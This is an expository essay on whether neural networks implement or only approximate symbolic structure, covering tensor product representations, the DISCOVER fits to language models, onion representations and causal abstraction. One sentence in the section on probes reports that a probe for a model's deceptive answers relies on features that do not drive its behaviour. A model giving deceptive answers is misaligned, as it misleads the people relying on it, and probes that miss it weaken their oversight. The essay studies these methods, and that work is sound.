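This reply works only if there is evidence from inside the network, and some internal evidence is weak. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss probes, small classifiers trained to read some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the property. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even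 though the pond doesn't represent it.

Interventions are better evidence. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation on which one variable directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. McCoy and colleagues' edit, which made a language model treat "clever" as describing the lawyer instead of the doctor, tests for causation in this sense.

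Multiple realizability can even favour symbolic descriptions. Robert Van Gulick, another commentator on Smolensky, followed Putnam in arguing that a higher-level regularity that stays much the same across large differences in the underlying structure is often the one that matters for explanation. If a hundred past-tense networks with different weights all approximated the rule "add -ed", the rule would describe something they had in common, which a list of one network's weights would not. Researchers would first have to look inside enough of the networks to know that they were alike in more than their outputs.

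### Approximation or implementation?

An implementationalist could accept nearly all of this and still say that the network runs a symbolic program. Smolensky used "implementation" in the strict sense, in which the program describes exactly what the machine does at the program's own level. He called the looser relation between quantum and classical mechanics "refinement". In refinement, the higher-level laws are wrong in some cases, and only the lower level explains which cases and how.

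A network that Smolensky and Riley built to reason about a simple electrical circuit is a clear example of a network for which a symbolic description is approximately true. It answers questions such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. They set its connections by hand to act as soft constraints, each of which the others can override. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network provably reaches the answer that Ohm's law and the other circuit laws require. Groups of units settle on parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a rule-based program would derive them.

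"It applies Ohm's law" is a good description of the network under those conditions. But if the network is given contradictory information, it settles on a state that satisfies as many of the laws as possible, and if it has too little time, it may settle on a worse one. This behavior follows from the soft constraints, but someone who thought Ohm's law was written inside the network would not expect it.

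Prince and Pinker objected that Smolensky had confused a description's level with its exactness. Nobody thinks that an account of the brain in terms of neurons is only approximate because an account in terms of atoms would be exact. They were right about the general point that a higher-level description need not be less exact than a lower-level one. The hand-built network that compares pairs of binary items does so without error, and that description is exact even though the network consists of ReLU units. Approximationism therefore can't follow just from the existence of a lower level. It requires a mismatch between the symbolic description's predictions and the network's activations, so it may be true of some networks and not others.

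A network's departures from a rule support approximationism more strongly when they have a pattern of their own, as "pang" does, and the pattern comes from the activations and weights. If the departures were random, an implementationalist could dismiss them as noise. A computer with a faulty memory chip sometimes departs from its program in this random way, and it is natural to say that it runs the program unreliably.

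McCoy and colleagues argue for limitivism, Smolensky's version of approximationism, using evidence from modern language models. They edited parts of the representations in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS in 31 ways, and on average the model responded as a symbol system would in about 90% of cases. They conclude that the model's behaviour depends on symbolic structure, but that the model doesn't treat this structure quite as a true symbol system would. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger, because some of the mismatches behind the second could have arisen if the researchers misidentified the structure or estimated its vectors imprecisely.

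In a more telling result, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the vectors that GPT-OSS forms at the full stop. Its accuracy was 0.71 on the model's own vectors and 0.96 on purely symbolic approximations of them, although it had never trained on the approximations. They infer that the decoder had come to rely on a symbolic structure that the real vectors realize imperfectly. If the mismatch were an error in the approximations, it would be odd for the decoder to perform better on them. But an implementationalist could accept this result, because a symbolic code with random noise added might produce it too.

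McCoy and colleagues accept that the deviations may be noise. They think it more likely that the deviations are useful, for example by letting a network combine rule-like processing with the fuzzier, statistical side of language, but they leave this to future research. They also don't say which limit is the relevant one. It could be unlimited training, unlimited network size, unlimited numerical precision, or the disappearance of noise. These possibilities lead to different predictions. For example, if the relevant limit is network size, larger networks should be closer to symbolic, other things being equal. Unless the limit is specified, "symbolic in the limit" adds little to "approximately symbolic".

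### Can part of a vector cause anything?

Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, also in a commentary on Smolensky, argued that either symbols and their parts help to explain what a network does, in which case the network implements them, or they don't, and cognitive science can do without them. Smolensky answered that this leaves out approximate explanation. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised a related objection that is harder to answer.

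In a Classical system, the symbol for John is physically present whenever the thought that John loves the girl is present, so it can have effects of its own. A vector has no such parts. The activations (3, 4) are the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), but also of (1, 1) and (2, 3), and of infinitely many other pairs. The network contains two units with activations of 3 and 4, and these produce all the effects. The supposed constituents exist only in someone's description of the vector, so they can't cause anything and therefore can't explain systematicity.

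Smolensky's article contains the start of a reply. Subtracting a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern for coffee, with features such as "brown liquid" and "burnt odour". Starting from a can or a tree instead of a cup would leave a somewhat different pattern, so no single coffee symbol recurs unchanged. But the patterns have much in common, so the network processes them in similar ways. Their rough similarity plays nearly the same role as the exact identity of a symbol in a Classical system.

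A more direct reply appeals to interventions. A vector can be divided up in many ways, but the network's weights make the rest of it respond more to some divisions than to others. Suppose the next unit has a weight of 1 from the first of the two units and 0 from the second. Changing the activations from (3, 4) to (3, 9) then doesn't affect it, but changing them from (3, 4) to (5, 4) does. If researchers replace one proposed constituent, leave the others as they were and get the change in behaviour that the symbolic description predicts, then the constituent makes a difference, which is enough for it to be a cause on the interventionist account.

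Fodor and McLaughlin could still insist that a cause must be a separate physical item. McCoy and colleagues' edits change every number in a vector, so their results wouldn't satisfy that demand. But the demand seems too strict, because the north-south part of a wind's velocity isn't a separate object either, and it can still carry a plane off course. The other half of the objection is stronger. Even if a trained network has constituents that matter, nothing so far explains why it had to acquire them, and the original challenge was to explain why systematic thought is the normal case.

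### How cheap is an approximation?

Any description approximates any system if the standard is loose enough. A critic can therefore object that approximationism avoids refutation only because it is empty, since its defenders can count every failure of a rule as evidence that the rule is approximate.

One of Smolensky's own examples illustrates the danger that a useful description may be only a metaphor. He and his colleagues built a network from people's descriptions of rooms, using 40 features such as whether a room has a window or a toilet. The network has no unit for bathrooms or offices, but when given a few features, it fills in others that usually go with them, as if it had a stored outline of each kind of room. Smolensky called these outlines useful, but allowed that they might be "merely metaphorical descriptions" of the process.

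The electrical network is different because it has been proved to obey the circuit laws under stated conditions. Smolensky's principle requires this kind of link, in which the approximate truth of the symbolic laws follows from the lower level and is not a coincidence. Such a proof is rarely possible for large trained networks. McCoy and colleagues, for example, leave for future work how networks build symbolic structure and how later layers process it. Researchers therefore have to rely on measurements, which can count against the description only if their terms are fixed in advance.

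Anyone who claims that a symbolic description is approximately true of a network must say which quantity it approximates. In the memory network with an overlap of 0.1, the rule correctly predicted which unit switched on but gave slightly wrong totals. A claim about a network's final answers is weaker than one about its internal vectors, and evidence for the first doesn't automatically support the second.

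The claim must also specify which inputs it covers. The rule "add -ed" might hold for regular verbs that sound unlike any irregular verb, but fail for verbs like "ping", which sounds like "sing". If so, the approximationist should state the restriction before the test, because anyone can make a rule look accurate by excluding its failures afterwards.

Whether the description is approximately true also depends on how much error we allow and how we count it. Someone might accept the rule if it predicts 95% of the network's past tenses, but nearly all the errors could fall on one family of verbs. That would be a reason to look for a better description even if the total error was acceptable.

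Finally, the approximationist has to say under which interventions the description should still hold, because a network that had memorised 460 past tenses one by one would also match "add -ed" perfectly on the regular verbs among them. If a network does something close to adding an ending, researchers should be able to remove the pattern for the ending while the network processes "walked", and the network should then output "walk".

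## How closely do symbol structures fit the representations of trained networks?

To test symbolic descriptions of trained networks, McCoy and colleagues took a formula that turns a symbol structure into a vector and fitted it to the networks' internal vectors. They then ran the networks with the fitted vectors in place of the original ones.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network has one vector for each word and represents a sentence by adding the vectors of its words. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Many interpretability methods assume something like this, known as the linear representation hypothesis. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, as do 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. A network therefore needs some way to tie each item to its position, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

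One way to represent where each word occurs in a sentence is to use a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". For 50,000 words and 20 positions, that would take a million vectors. Nothing would connect the two vectors for "cats", so the network would have to learn each use of the word separately.

### Tensor product representations

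Smolensky's 1990 solution uses a vector to represent each item, called a filler, and each position, called a role. The tensor product of a filler vector **f** and a role vector **r**, written **f** ⊗ **r**, is the grid of numbers obtained by multiplying every entry of **f** by every entry of **r**. Adding the grids for all the filler-role pairs gives a tensor product representation of the whole structure.

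For example, let the letter A be (1, 2) and B be (3, 1). Let the role "first" be (1, 1) and the role "second" be (0, 1). Each grid below has two rows.

| | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|
| Grid for the first letter | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Grid for the second letter | (0, 3), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 2) |
| Sum | (1, 4), (2, 3) | (3, 4), (1, 3) |

Adding the letters' vectors would give (4, 3) in either order, but the grids for AB and BA differ. A procedure called unbinding recovers the letters from a grid. To find the first letter of AB, we use the vector (1, 0), because its dot product with the vector for "first" is 1 and with the vector for "second" is 0. Its dot products with the two rows of the grid are 1 and 2, which give the vector for A. For the second letter we use (−1, 1), and the dot products are −1 + 4 = 3 and −2 + 3 = 1, which give the vector for B. Exact unbinding is always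 possible if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

A trained network has no reason to lay out its numbers so neatly. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow the grid to go through one further step, and their full formula is

W(Σ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b**

where W is a matrix of weights that can stretch, rotate or compress the grid, and **b** is a constant vector. Written in a line, the grid for AB is (1, 4, 2, 3). Suppose that W replaces each pair of neighbouring numbers with their sum and difference, and that **b** adds 1 to everything. AB then becomes (6, −2, 6, 0), which looks like nothing in particular, although anyone who knows W and **b** can undo the change and unbind the letters as before.

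The formula is still restrictive, because a filler in a given role must contribute the same vector whatever the rest of the structure contains. If roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would break this rule.

### Replacing a network's encodings

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. They explain it with a network trained to reverse lists of up to six letters. The network has an encoder, which turns the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder, which produces the reversed list from that vector. Both are gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update their activations after each. The method has four steps:

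1. Train the target network. All ten copies reversed every list in a test set that they had not trained on.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions the network keeps track of.
3. Fit the formula. A training procedure adjusts the filler vectors, role vectors, W and **b** until the formula's output for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's.
4. Discard the encoder, give the formula's vectors to the original decoder and count how often it still produces the whole list correctly.

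The decoder never trains on the fitted vectors, so it can't adapt to them. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

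The neighbour scheme is close to the one Rumelhart and McClelland built into their past-tense network. The bag of words is a baseline, since it records which letters occur but not where.

With bidirectional roles, even the worst of the ten reversing networks produced the right list 99.98% of the time. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. Left-to-right roles did badly, so the method can reject a plausible hypothesis about how a network encodes a list.

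McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis on copying, reversing and interleaving, which takes letters alternately from the two ends of a list. They used feed-forward networks, GRUs and Transformers, the design behind most language models. A standard Transformer produces a vector for every letter, so no single vector has to hold much structure. They therefore added a version whose decoder could see only the vector at the first position. With bidirectional roles, this version averaged 0.973 on reversing, and the other eleven combinations of network and task all averaged above 0.99.

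The bag of words failed throughout. Neighbour roles always fit worse than bidirectional ones, although there are far more of them, so the good fits don't come merely from having more numbers to adjust. The fit was looser when the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The best role scheme for the standard Transformer reached only 0.871 on this task, and a bag of words did reasonably well this time. The networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it.

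### Seven language models

Large networks trained on ordinary text don't necessarily behave like small ones trained on lists. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), which introduced the method, found that the standard sentence encoders of the time did not seem to learn robust representations of structure.

In the newer work, McCoy and colleagues used seven language models with public weights: Gemma-3, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1. These models have no single vector for a sentence, but the vector at the full stop can draw on everything before it. They first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector. The decoder was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", typically over 85% accurate for lists of three to five nouns, and typically over 50% accurate for complex sentences, where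 one wrong word counted as failure.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the decoder vectors from the fitted formula. It remained perfect on the simple sentences and did about as well as before on the lists. On complex sentences it did better than before, which they count as evidence of an imperfectly realized symbol structure. Roles based on position in the word order fitted the full stops much better than the grammatical roles a linguist might have hoped for, even when the decoder had to produce a parse of the sentence.

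Reconstructing the words is an easier standard to meet than matching the activations. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, report both measures for a similar set of small networks, which copied or reversed lists of six numbers. The decoder succeeded with 99.97% of the fitted vectors, while the formula accounted for about 94% of the variation in the activations. For simple sentences in three language models, they report only that the formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation.

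So the formula may miss as much as two-fifths of the variation, and random noise is unlikely to explain it. Only the subject, verb and object change in these sentences, so the same three words always produce the same vector at the full stop. The missing variation must come from an imperfect fit or from the way particular words combine. For instance, changing "actor" to "chef" might have one effect before "helped the linguist" and another before "helped the pilot", a difference the formula cannot represent. Such differences could be unimportant to the model, but a decoder trained only to recover the three words would not show whether they matter.

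Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, also look for this structure in language models. Their probes decode it from the activations, whereas DISCOVER tests whether the activations can be rebuilt from it. Rebuilding is the more demanding test because a probe can succeed even when the structure accounts for only a small part of the activation vector.

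### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

The full-stop experiments do not show whether a language model itself uses the structure, because a newly trained decoder read the representations. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence (making it passive, changing its tense and turning it into a question). They fitted the formula at each of the model's 25 layers and replaced the model's vectors with the formula's output for the entire part of the prompt that varied between examples. GPT-OSS then had to answer using these replacements.

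With the best role scheme, average accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's normal accuracy on every task, with the largest drop on arithmetic. This scheme assumes that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones, in roles specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list x" or "adjective describing the object". Schemes in which a vector encodes only its own token did worse, as did the bag of words. On the three grammatical tasks, plain word order did almost as well as grammatical roles.

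GPT-OSS normally solves only 76% of the syllogisms, and a similar score with the fitted vectors doesn't show that the model gets the same ones wrong. The researchers also wrote the rules that assign the roles, using their own knowledge of each task. A detailed role scheme can fit a network that encodes far fewer distinctions, because the fitting procedure can leave the extra ones unused. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that some tensor product representation fits, not that they have found the simplest one.

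### Editing one part of a structure

If a vector is a sum of filler-role pairs, we should be able to change one pair without changing the others. McCoy and colleagues move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer by subtracting the word's fitted contribution as the subject's adjective and adding its contribution as the object's adjective. Later tokens also carry information about "clever", so the researchers make the matching change to those tokens' vectors at every layer.

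Most of the edits to GPT-OSS succeeded, as these examples with 100 edits of each type illustrate:

| Edit | Share with the expected answer |
|---|---|
| Replace a number, as in −2 + 3 × −4 to −2 + 8 × −4 | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |

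When the researchers edited only the affected word's vectors, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but moving it worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in one place and spreads information about sentence structure over many tokens.

To test whether moving "clever" changes only its place in the word order, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that make the same change in word order but different grammatical changes. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth. The same is true in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but there "librarian" is part of a phrase describing the object, rather than the object itself. If only word order mattered, the vector for one edit should work on the other sentence. On this pair it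 never did, while the correct vector always did. In some of the eight comparisons, though, the wrong vector often worked, in up to 61% of cases when the sentence contained a relative clause. Grammatical structure clearly affects GPT-OSS's representations, but in those sentences word order seems to affect them too.

### Combinations left out of the fitting

A close fit can occur even when fillers and roles don't combine systematically. McCoy and colleagues showed this with two encoders they built. One used the tensor product formula, and the other used an unrelated random vector for each letter-position pair. Decoders learned to copy lists almost perfectly from both, and DISCOVER fitted both well. With enough dimensions, the tensor product formula can fit a separate vector for every pair, as in the million-vector solution to the binding problem.

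The two networks differed in how well the formula handled letter-position pairs left out of the fitting. Suppose none of the lists used for fitting has A in first place. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the vectors for A in other positions and for other letters in first place are enough to predict the vector for A in first place. These predictions succeeded for the tensor product encoder and failed completely for the encoder with random vectors.

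McCoy and colleagues ran the same test on the trained networks. A method that didn't combine pairs systematically could at best place the leftover letters at random, which would be right half the time for two unseen pairs and one time in six for three. The formula clearly beat this baseline for all the list networks except the interleaving Transformer, and for all seven language models. It also beat the baseline for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. On the arithmetic examples used to tune the method, accuracy with two unseen pairs was 0.43, slightly below chance.

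The results depend on tuning, because the formula often generalised only with a penalty for using unnecessary dimensions. For three language models, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. But the penalty is meant to block the separate-vector solution, and the procedure failed on random vectors, which suggests that it doesn't find systematic structure everywhere.

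This is the best evidence here that the networks do more than store combinations one by one. But the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, not from the networks, so it does not show that the networks can handle new combinations. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen had earlier found that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may build systematic representations only for combinations in their training data. If so, these representations explain less about systematicity than a Classical system would, because a system with the rule for English sentences can use a familiar noun in a new position.

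### Onion representations

Unbinding reads any position directly, but some networks store a list in a form that doesn't allow this. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs of various sizes to repeat up to nine symbols. They expected each position to have its own set of directions in the network's activations. The largest networks worked this way, but the smallest marked each symbol's position by the magnitude of its representation.

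As a simplified example, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The list ABA is then the sum, (1.01, 0.1). The largest entry belongs to A, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0.01, 0.1). B's entry is now the largest, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1), leaving (0.01, 0), from which it outputs the final A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

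They tested the idea by replacing one symbol in a stored list and checking whether the network then produced the edited list:

| Units in the network | Edit assuming separate directions | Edit assuming pairs of neighbouring symbols | Edit assuming an onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
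| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Csordás and colleagues present the small networks as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks encode every concept as a direction. They tested only GRUs, but they suspect that language models could develop something similar, since these models also have to fit many features into limited space. An onion works better for a list that the network reads out in order than for information it might need in any order.

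The tensor product formula can still describe an onion. In the simplified example, A and B are fillers, and the roles are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Exact unbinding fails, however, because reading the first symbol would require a number that gives 1 when multiplied by 1 and 0 when multiplied by 0.1, and no such number exists. The real networks use a different scale for each unit, but the formula covers that too. DISCOVER could therefore fit an onion well. McCoy and colleagues' GRUs had 64 units and did similar tasks, so some of them may have used onions. Zhang and McCoy's results on somewhat larger networks are at least compatible with this. Simple linear probes were less accurate at some positions in GRUs, even though the fitted formula almost always preserved the output.

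### From representations to operations

A symbolic representation doesn't guarantee symbolic operations, as onion representations help show. Two networks could both have vectors that fit the tensor product formula, yet one might read each position directly while the other removed the symbols one at a time, in order. McCoy and colleagues say they don't claim that networks compute tensor products. They compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow.

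*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) examines the operations more directly. It describes three stages in the attention heads of language models, the components that carry information between tokens. Heads in early layers turn tokens into abstract variables according to how the tokens are related. Heads in intermediate layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and heads in later layers retrieve the token that belongs to that variable. This description is much closer to an algorithm than a formula for vectors is, but it is based on abstract reasoning tasks and can't be assumed to hold when GPT-OSS does arithmetic or changes a verb's tense.

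The edits provide some evidence about operations, because GPT-OSS usually responds to a changed part as a symbol system would. In the arithmetic example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 changes the answer from −14 to −34. But the model could produce these answers by multiplying first and then adding, or by combining all three numbers in some way that never produces −12 as a separate result. The fitted formula has fillers only for the tokens in the prompt, so it contains no symbol for the product. To show that GPT-OSS multiplies and then adds, researchers would have to find activations that stand for −12, change them to stand for −20, and see whether the answer becomes −22.

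## What would show that a network implements an algorithm?

An experiment like the one with −12 and −20 would be good evidence that GPT-OSS multiplies and then adds, because many other procedures would not produce the new answer. The theory of causal abstraction uses this kind of experiment to define when a network implements an algorithm.

### What a probe can miss

Matching outputs is much weaker evidence, since the comparing, counting and look-up networks for binary equality all give the same sixteen answers. A probe at least examines the inside of the network. But *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network in which perfect probes would support the wrong algorithm. It adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, using three hidden units:

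| Hidden unit | Activation | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | *i* + *j* | 0 |
| Second | *i* + *j* + *k* | 1 |
| Third | *k* | 0 |

The network's second unit adds *i*, *j* and *k* in one step, and the output copies that unit. The first and third units don't affect the output, so changing the first unit from 5 to 500 would not change the answer. A researcher who suspected that the network adds *i* and *j* and then adds *k* to the result would still find, using probes, *i* + *j* in the first unit and *k* in the third, without error.

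Something similar happens in trained language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers took a probe that separates truthful from deceptive answers, split the model's activations into features, and changed the features the probe relied on. Their results suggest that many of these features help the probe without driving the model's behaviour. A probe may also detect the wrong property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that instead picks up how common a word is, because the two are correlated.

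### Causal models and interventions

To compare a network with an algorithm, we first write both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and a mechanism for each one, which fixes its value given the values of other variables. The comparing algorithm for binary equality has seven variables:

- *A*₁ to *A*₄ are the four items.
- *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ match, and 0 otherwise.
- *B*₂ is 1 if *A*₃ and *A*₄ match, and 0 otherwise.
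- *C* is 1 (yes) if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal, and 0 (no) otherwise.

Running the model means computing the variables' values in order, starting from the input. A neural network is also a causal model. Each unit is a variable, and its incoming weights, bias and activation function make up its mechanism.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and overrides the mechanism that normally determines it. On the input 1011, *B*₁ is 0, *B*₂ is 1 and the answer is no. If we set *B*₂ to 0, the answer becomes yes, although the third and fourth items still match. Unlike a change to the input, the intervention leaves *A*₃ and *A*₄ unchanged and affects only later steps.

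In an interchange intervention, researchers run the system on a source input, record the value of a variable, and then run the system on a base input with the variable set to the recorded value. This is convenient for networks because researchers can copy the activations from a run in which the pair differs, without knowing in advance which activations represent "different".

### The consistency condition

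Geiger, Harding and Icard state the central requirement in one equation:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level model (the algorithm). Lᵢ is the network under intervention *i*, and Run(Lᵢ) is the list of all its values after it runs. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions.

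The equation compares the results of two procedures. In the first, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate its final state into the algorithm's terms. In the second, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The network and the algorithm are consistent if both procedures give the same values for every intervention that ω covers. If the only intervention is to supply an input, consistency means that the algorithm's intermediate values and answer match the network's on an ordinary run. If ω covers other interventions, the values must also match in situations that might never arise by themselves.

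Some interventions on the network have no counterpart in the algorithm, and ω doesn't cover them. For instance, if two units together correspond to *B*₁, changing only one of them may not correspond to setting *B*₁ to any value.

In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, τ assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of units. No unit belongs to two groups, and some units may belong to none. A rule for each group converts the group's activations into the variable's value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that any such translation consists of three operations: ignoring some units, merging each group of units into a single variable, and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish.

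### A network checked by hand

The equality network in Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper has a slightly larger second hidden layer than the simplified version used earlier. Its first hidden layer is the same, with two ReLU units for each pair, one for each order of subtraction. At most one of the first two units is above 0, so their sum is D₁, the size of the difference within the first pair. The other two units add up to D₂, the size of the difference within the second pair.

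The second hidden layer has four ReLU units, which compute D₁ − D₂, D₂ − D₁, D₁ and D₂. Their weights to the output are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

ReLU(|D₁ − D₂| − 0.99(D₁ + D₂))

An output of 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. With binary items, D₁ and D₂ can only be 0 or 1, and each row of this table covers four of the sixteen inputs:

| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | Total before ReLU | Output | Answer |
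|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The terms with 0.99 don't change these answers, but they matter for other numbers. The items 1, 2, 1 and 4 form two pairs that both differ, so the answer should be yes. Here D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 3, and |D₁ − D₂| alone would give 2, meaning no. Subtracting 0.99 × (D₁ + D₂), or 3.96, makes the total negative, so the output is 0, which correctly means yes. The network still goes wrong when both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other, so even this hand-built network implements the comparing algorithm only over a limited range of inputs.

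To show that the network implements comparing on binary inputs, let *B*₁ correspond to the first two hidden units and *B*₂ to the next two. Each variable is 1 if its two units are equal, which happens only when both are 0. *C* corresponds to the output, and no variable corresponds to the second hidden layer.

Now we swap *B*₂, with 1011 as the base and 0001 as the source. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) on the base, where the answer is no, and (0, 0, 0, 1) on the source. Copying the last two activations from the source gives (1, 0, 0, 1), so D₁ and D₂ are both 1, the output is 0 and the answer is yes. In the algorithm, *B*₁ is 0 on the base and *B*₂ is 0 on the source. They are equal, so the algorithm also gives yes.

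The table also covers the other swaps, because every interchange of *B*₁, *B*₂ or both leaves the network with one of the four combinations of D₁ and D₂ listed there. In each row, the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does for the corresponding values of *B*₁ and *B*₂.

The same network does not implement counting. On the inputs 0000 and 0011, all its hidden activations are 0, but the counts are 0 and 2, so no rule could recover the count from any group of hidden units. The counting network, in turn, does not implement the other algorithm. Its hidden layer is (2, 1, 0, 0) on both 0011 and 0101, but the first pair matches in only one of them, so its hidden units do not determine the value of *B*₁. The consistency condition therefore distinguishes the two networks, which no test of their outputs could do.

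The swap also makes it fairly concrete what it means for hidden units to represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. After the swap, the last two units are in the state for "different" even though the third and fourth items match, and the network's answer changes accordingly. So the network uses the information, and the units can misrepresent the pair.

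### Describing the activations along different axes

Someone chose the weights of that network so that each variable would have its own units. Training does not usually produce this arrangement, since one unit often contributes to several variables and one variable is spread over many units. Grouping then fails even if the network contains the right variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "and" for two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, where 1 is true and 0 is false. Its first hidden unit is 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and its second is 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂. The output is their sum minus 1.8, and an output above 0 means true. The network gives the right answer on all four input pairs.

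A natural choice is to match the first hidden unit with the first input and the second with the second input. We can test this with (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. Replacing the first input's value with "true" should make the answer true.

| | First unit | Second unit | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source: true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
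| Base with the first unit from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the first unit gives the wrong answer because that unit holds only part of the first input's value. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating the activations back separates the inputs again. If we swap the first coordinate after this rotation and then return to the original axes, both units change and the answer is correct.

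A rotation is an example of what Geiger, Harding and Icard call a translation. A translation gives every state of the network a new description without losing information, so it can always be reversed. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some acceptable translation of the network, followed by grouping, yields the algorithm. They call this abstraction-under-translation. The account depends heavily on which translations count as acceptable, because if every reversible translation were allowed, almost any accurate network would implement almost any algorithm for its task.

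### Distributed alignment search

In the "and" example we know the right rotation because we know the weights. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues learn it with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions to give each variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activation vectors.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and let the network finish.
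4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching interchange, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat over many pairs of inputs. For a single source, the network continues from the vector

R⁻¹((I − P)R**h**_base + PR**h**_source)

where R is the rotation, R⁻¹ reverses it, P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to 0, and I − P does the opposite. The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout, and only R changes. That matters because a procedure that could also adjust the network's weights might create the structure it was supposed to find.

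Learning the rotation also avoids an infeasible search, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32, even before considering rotations. But DAS doesn't choose the layer, and *PLOT* (2026) points out that finding the right place may require fitting and testing alignments at many sites. Researchers have nevertheless applied DAS to large language models, for example to study how these models use pronouns and how a Llama model does arithmetic.

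The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. For a balanced task with two answers, guessing would give an IIA of 50%.

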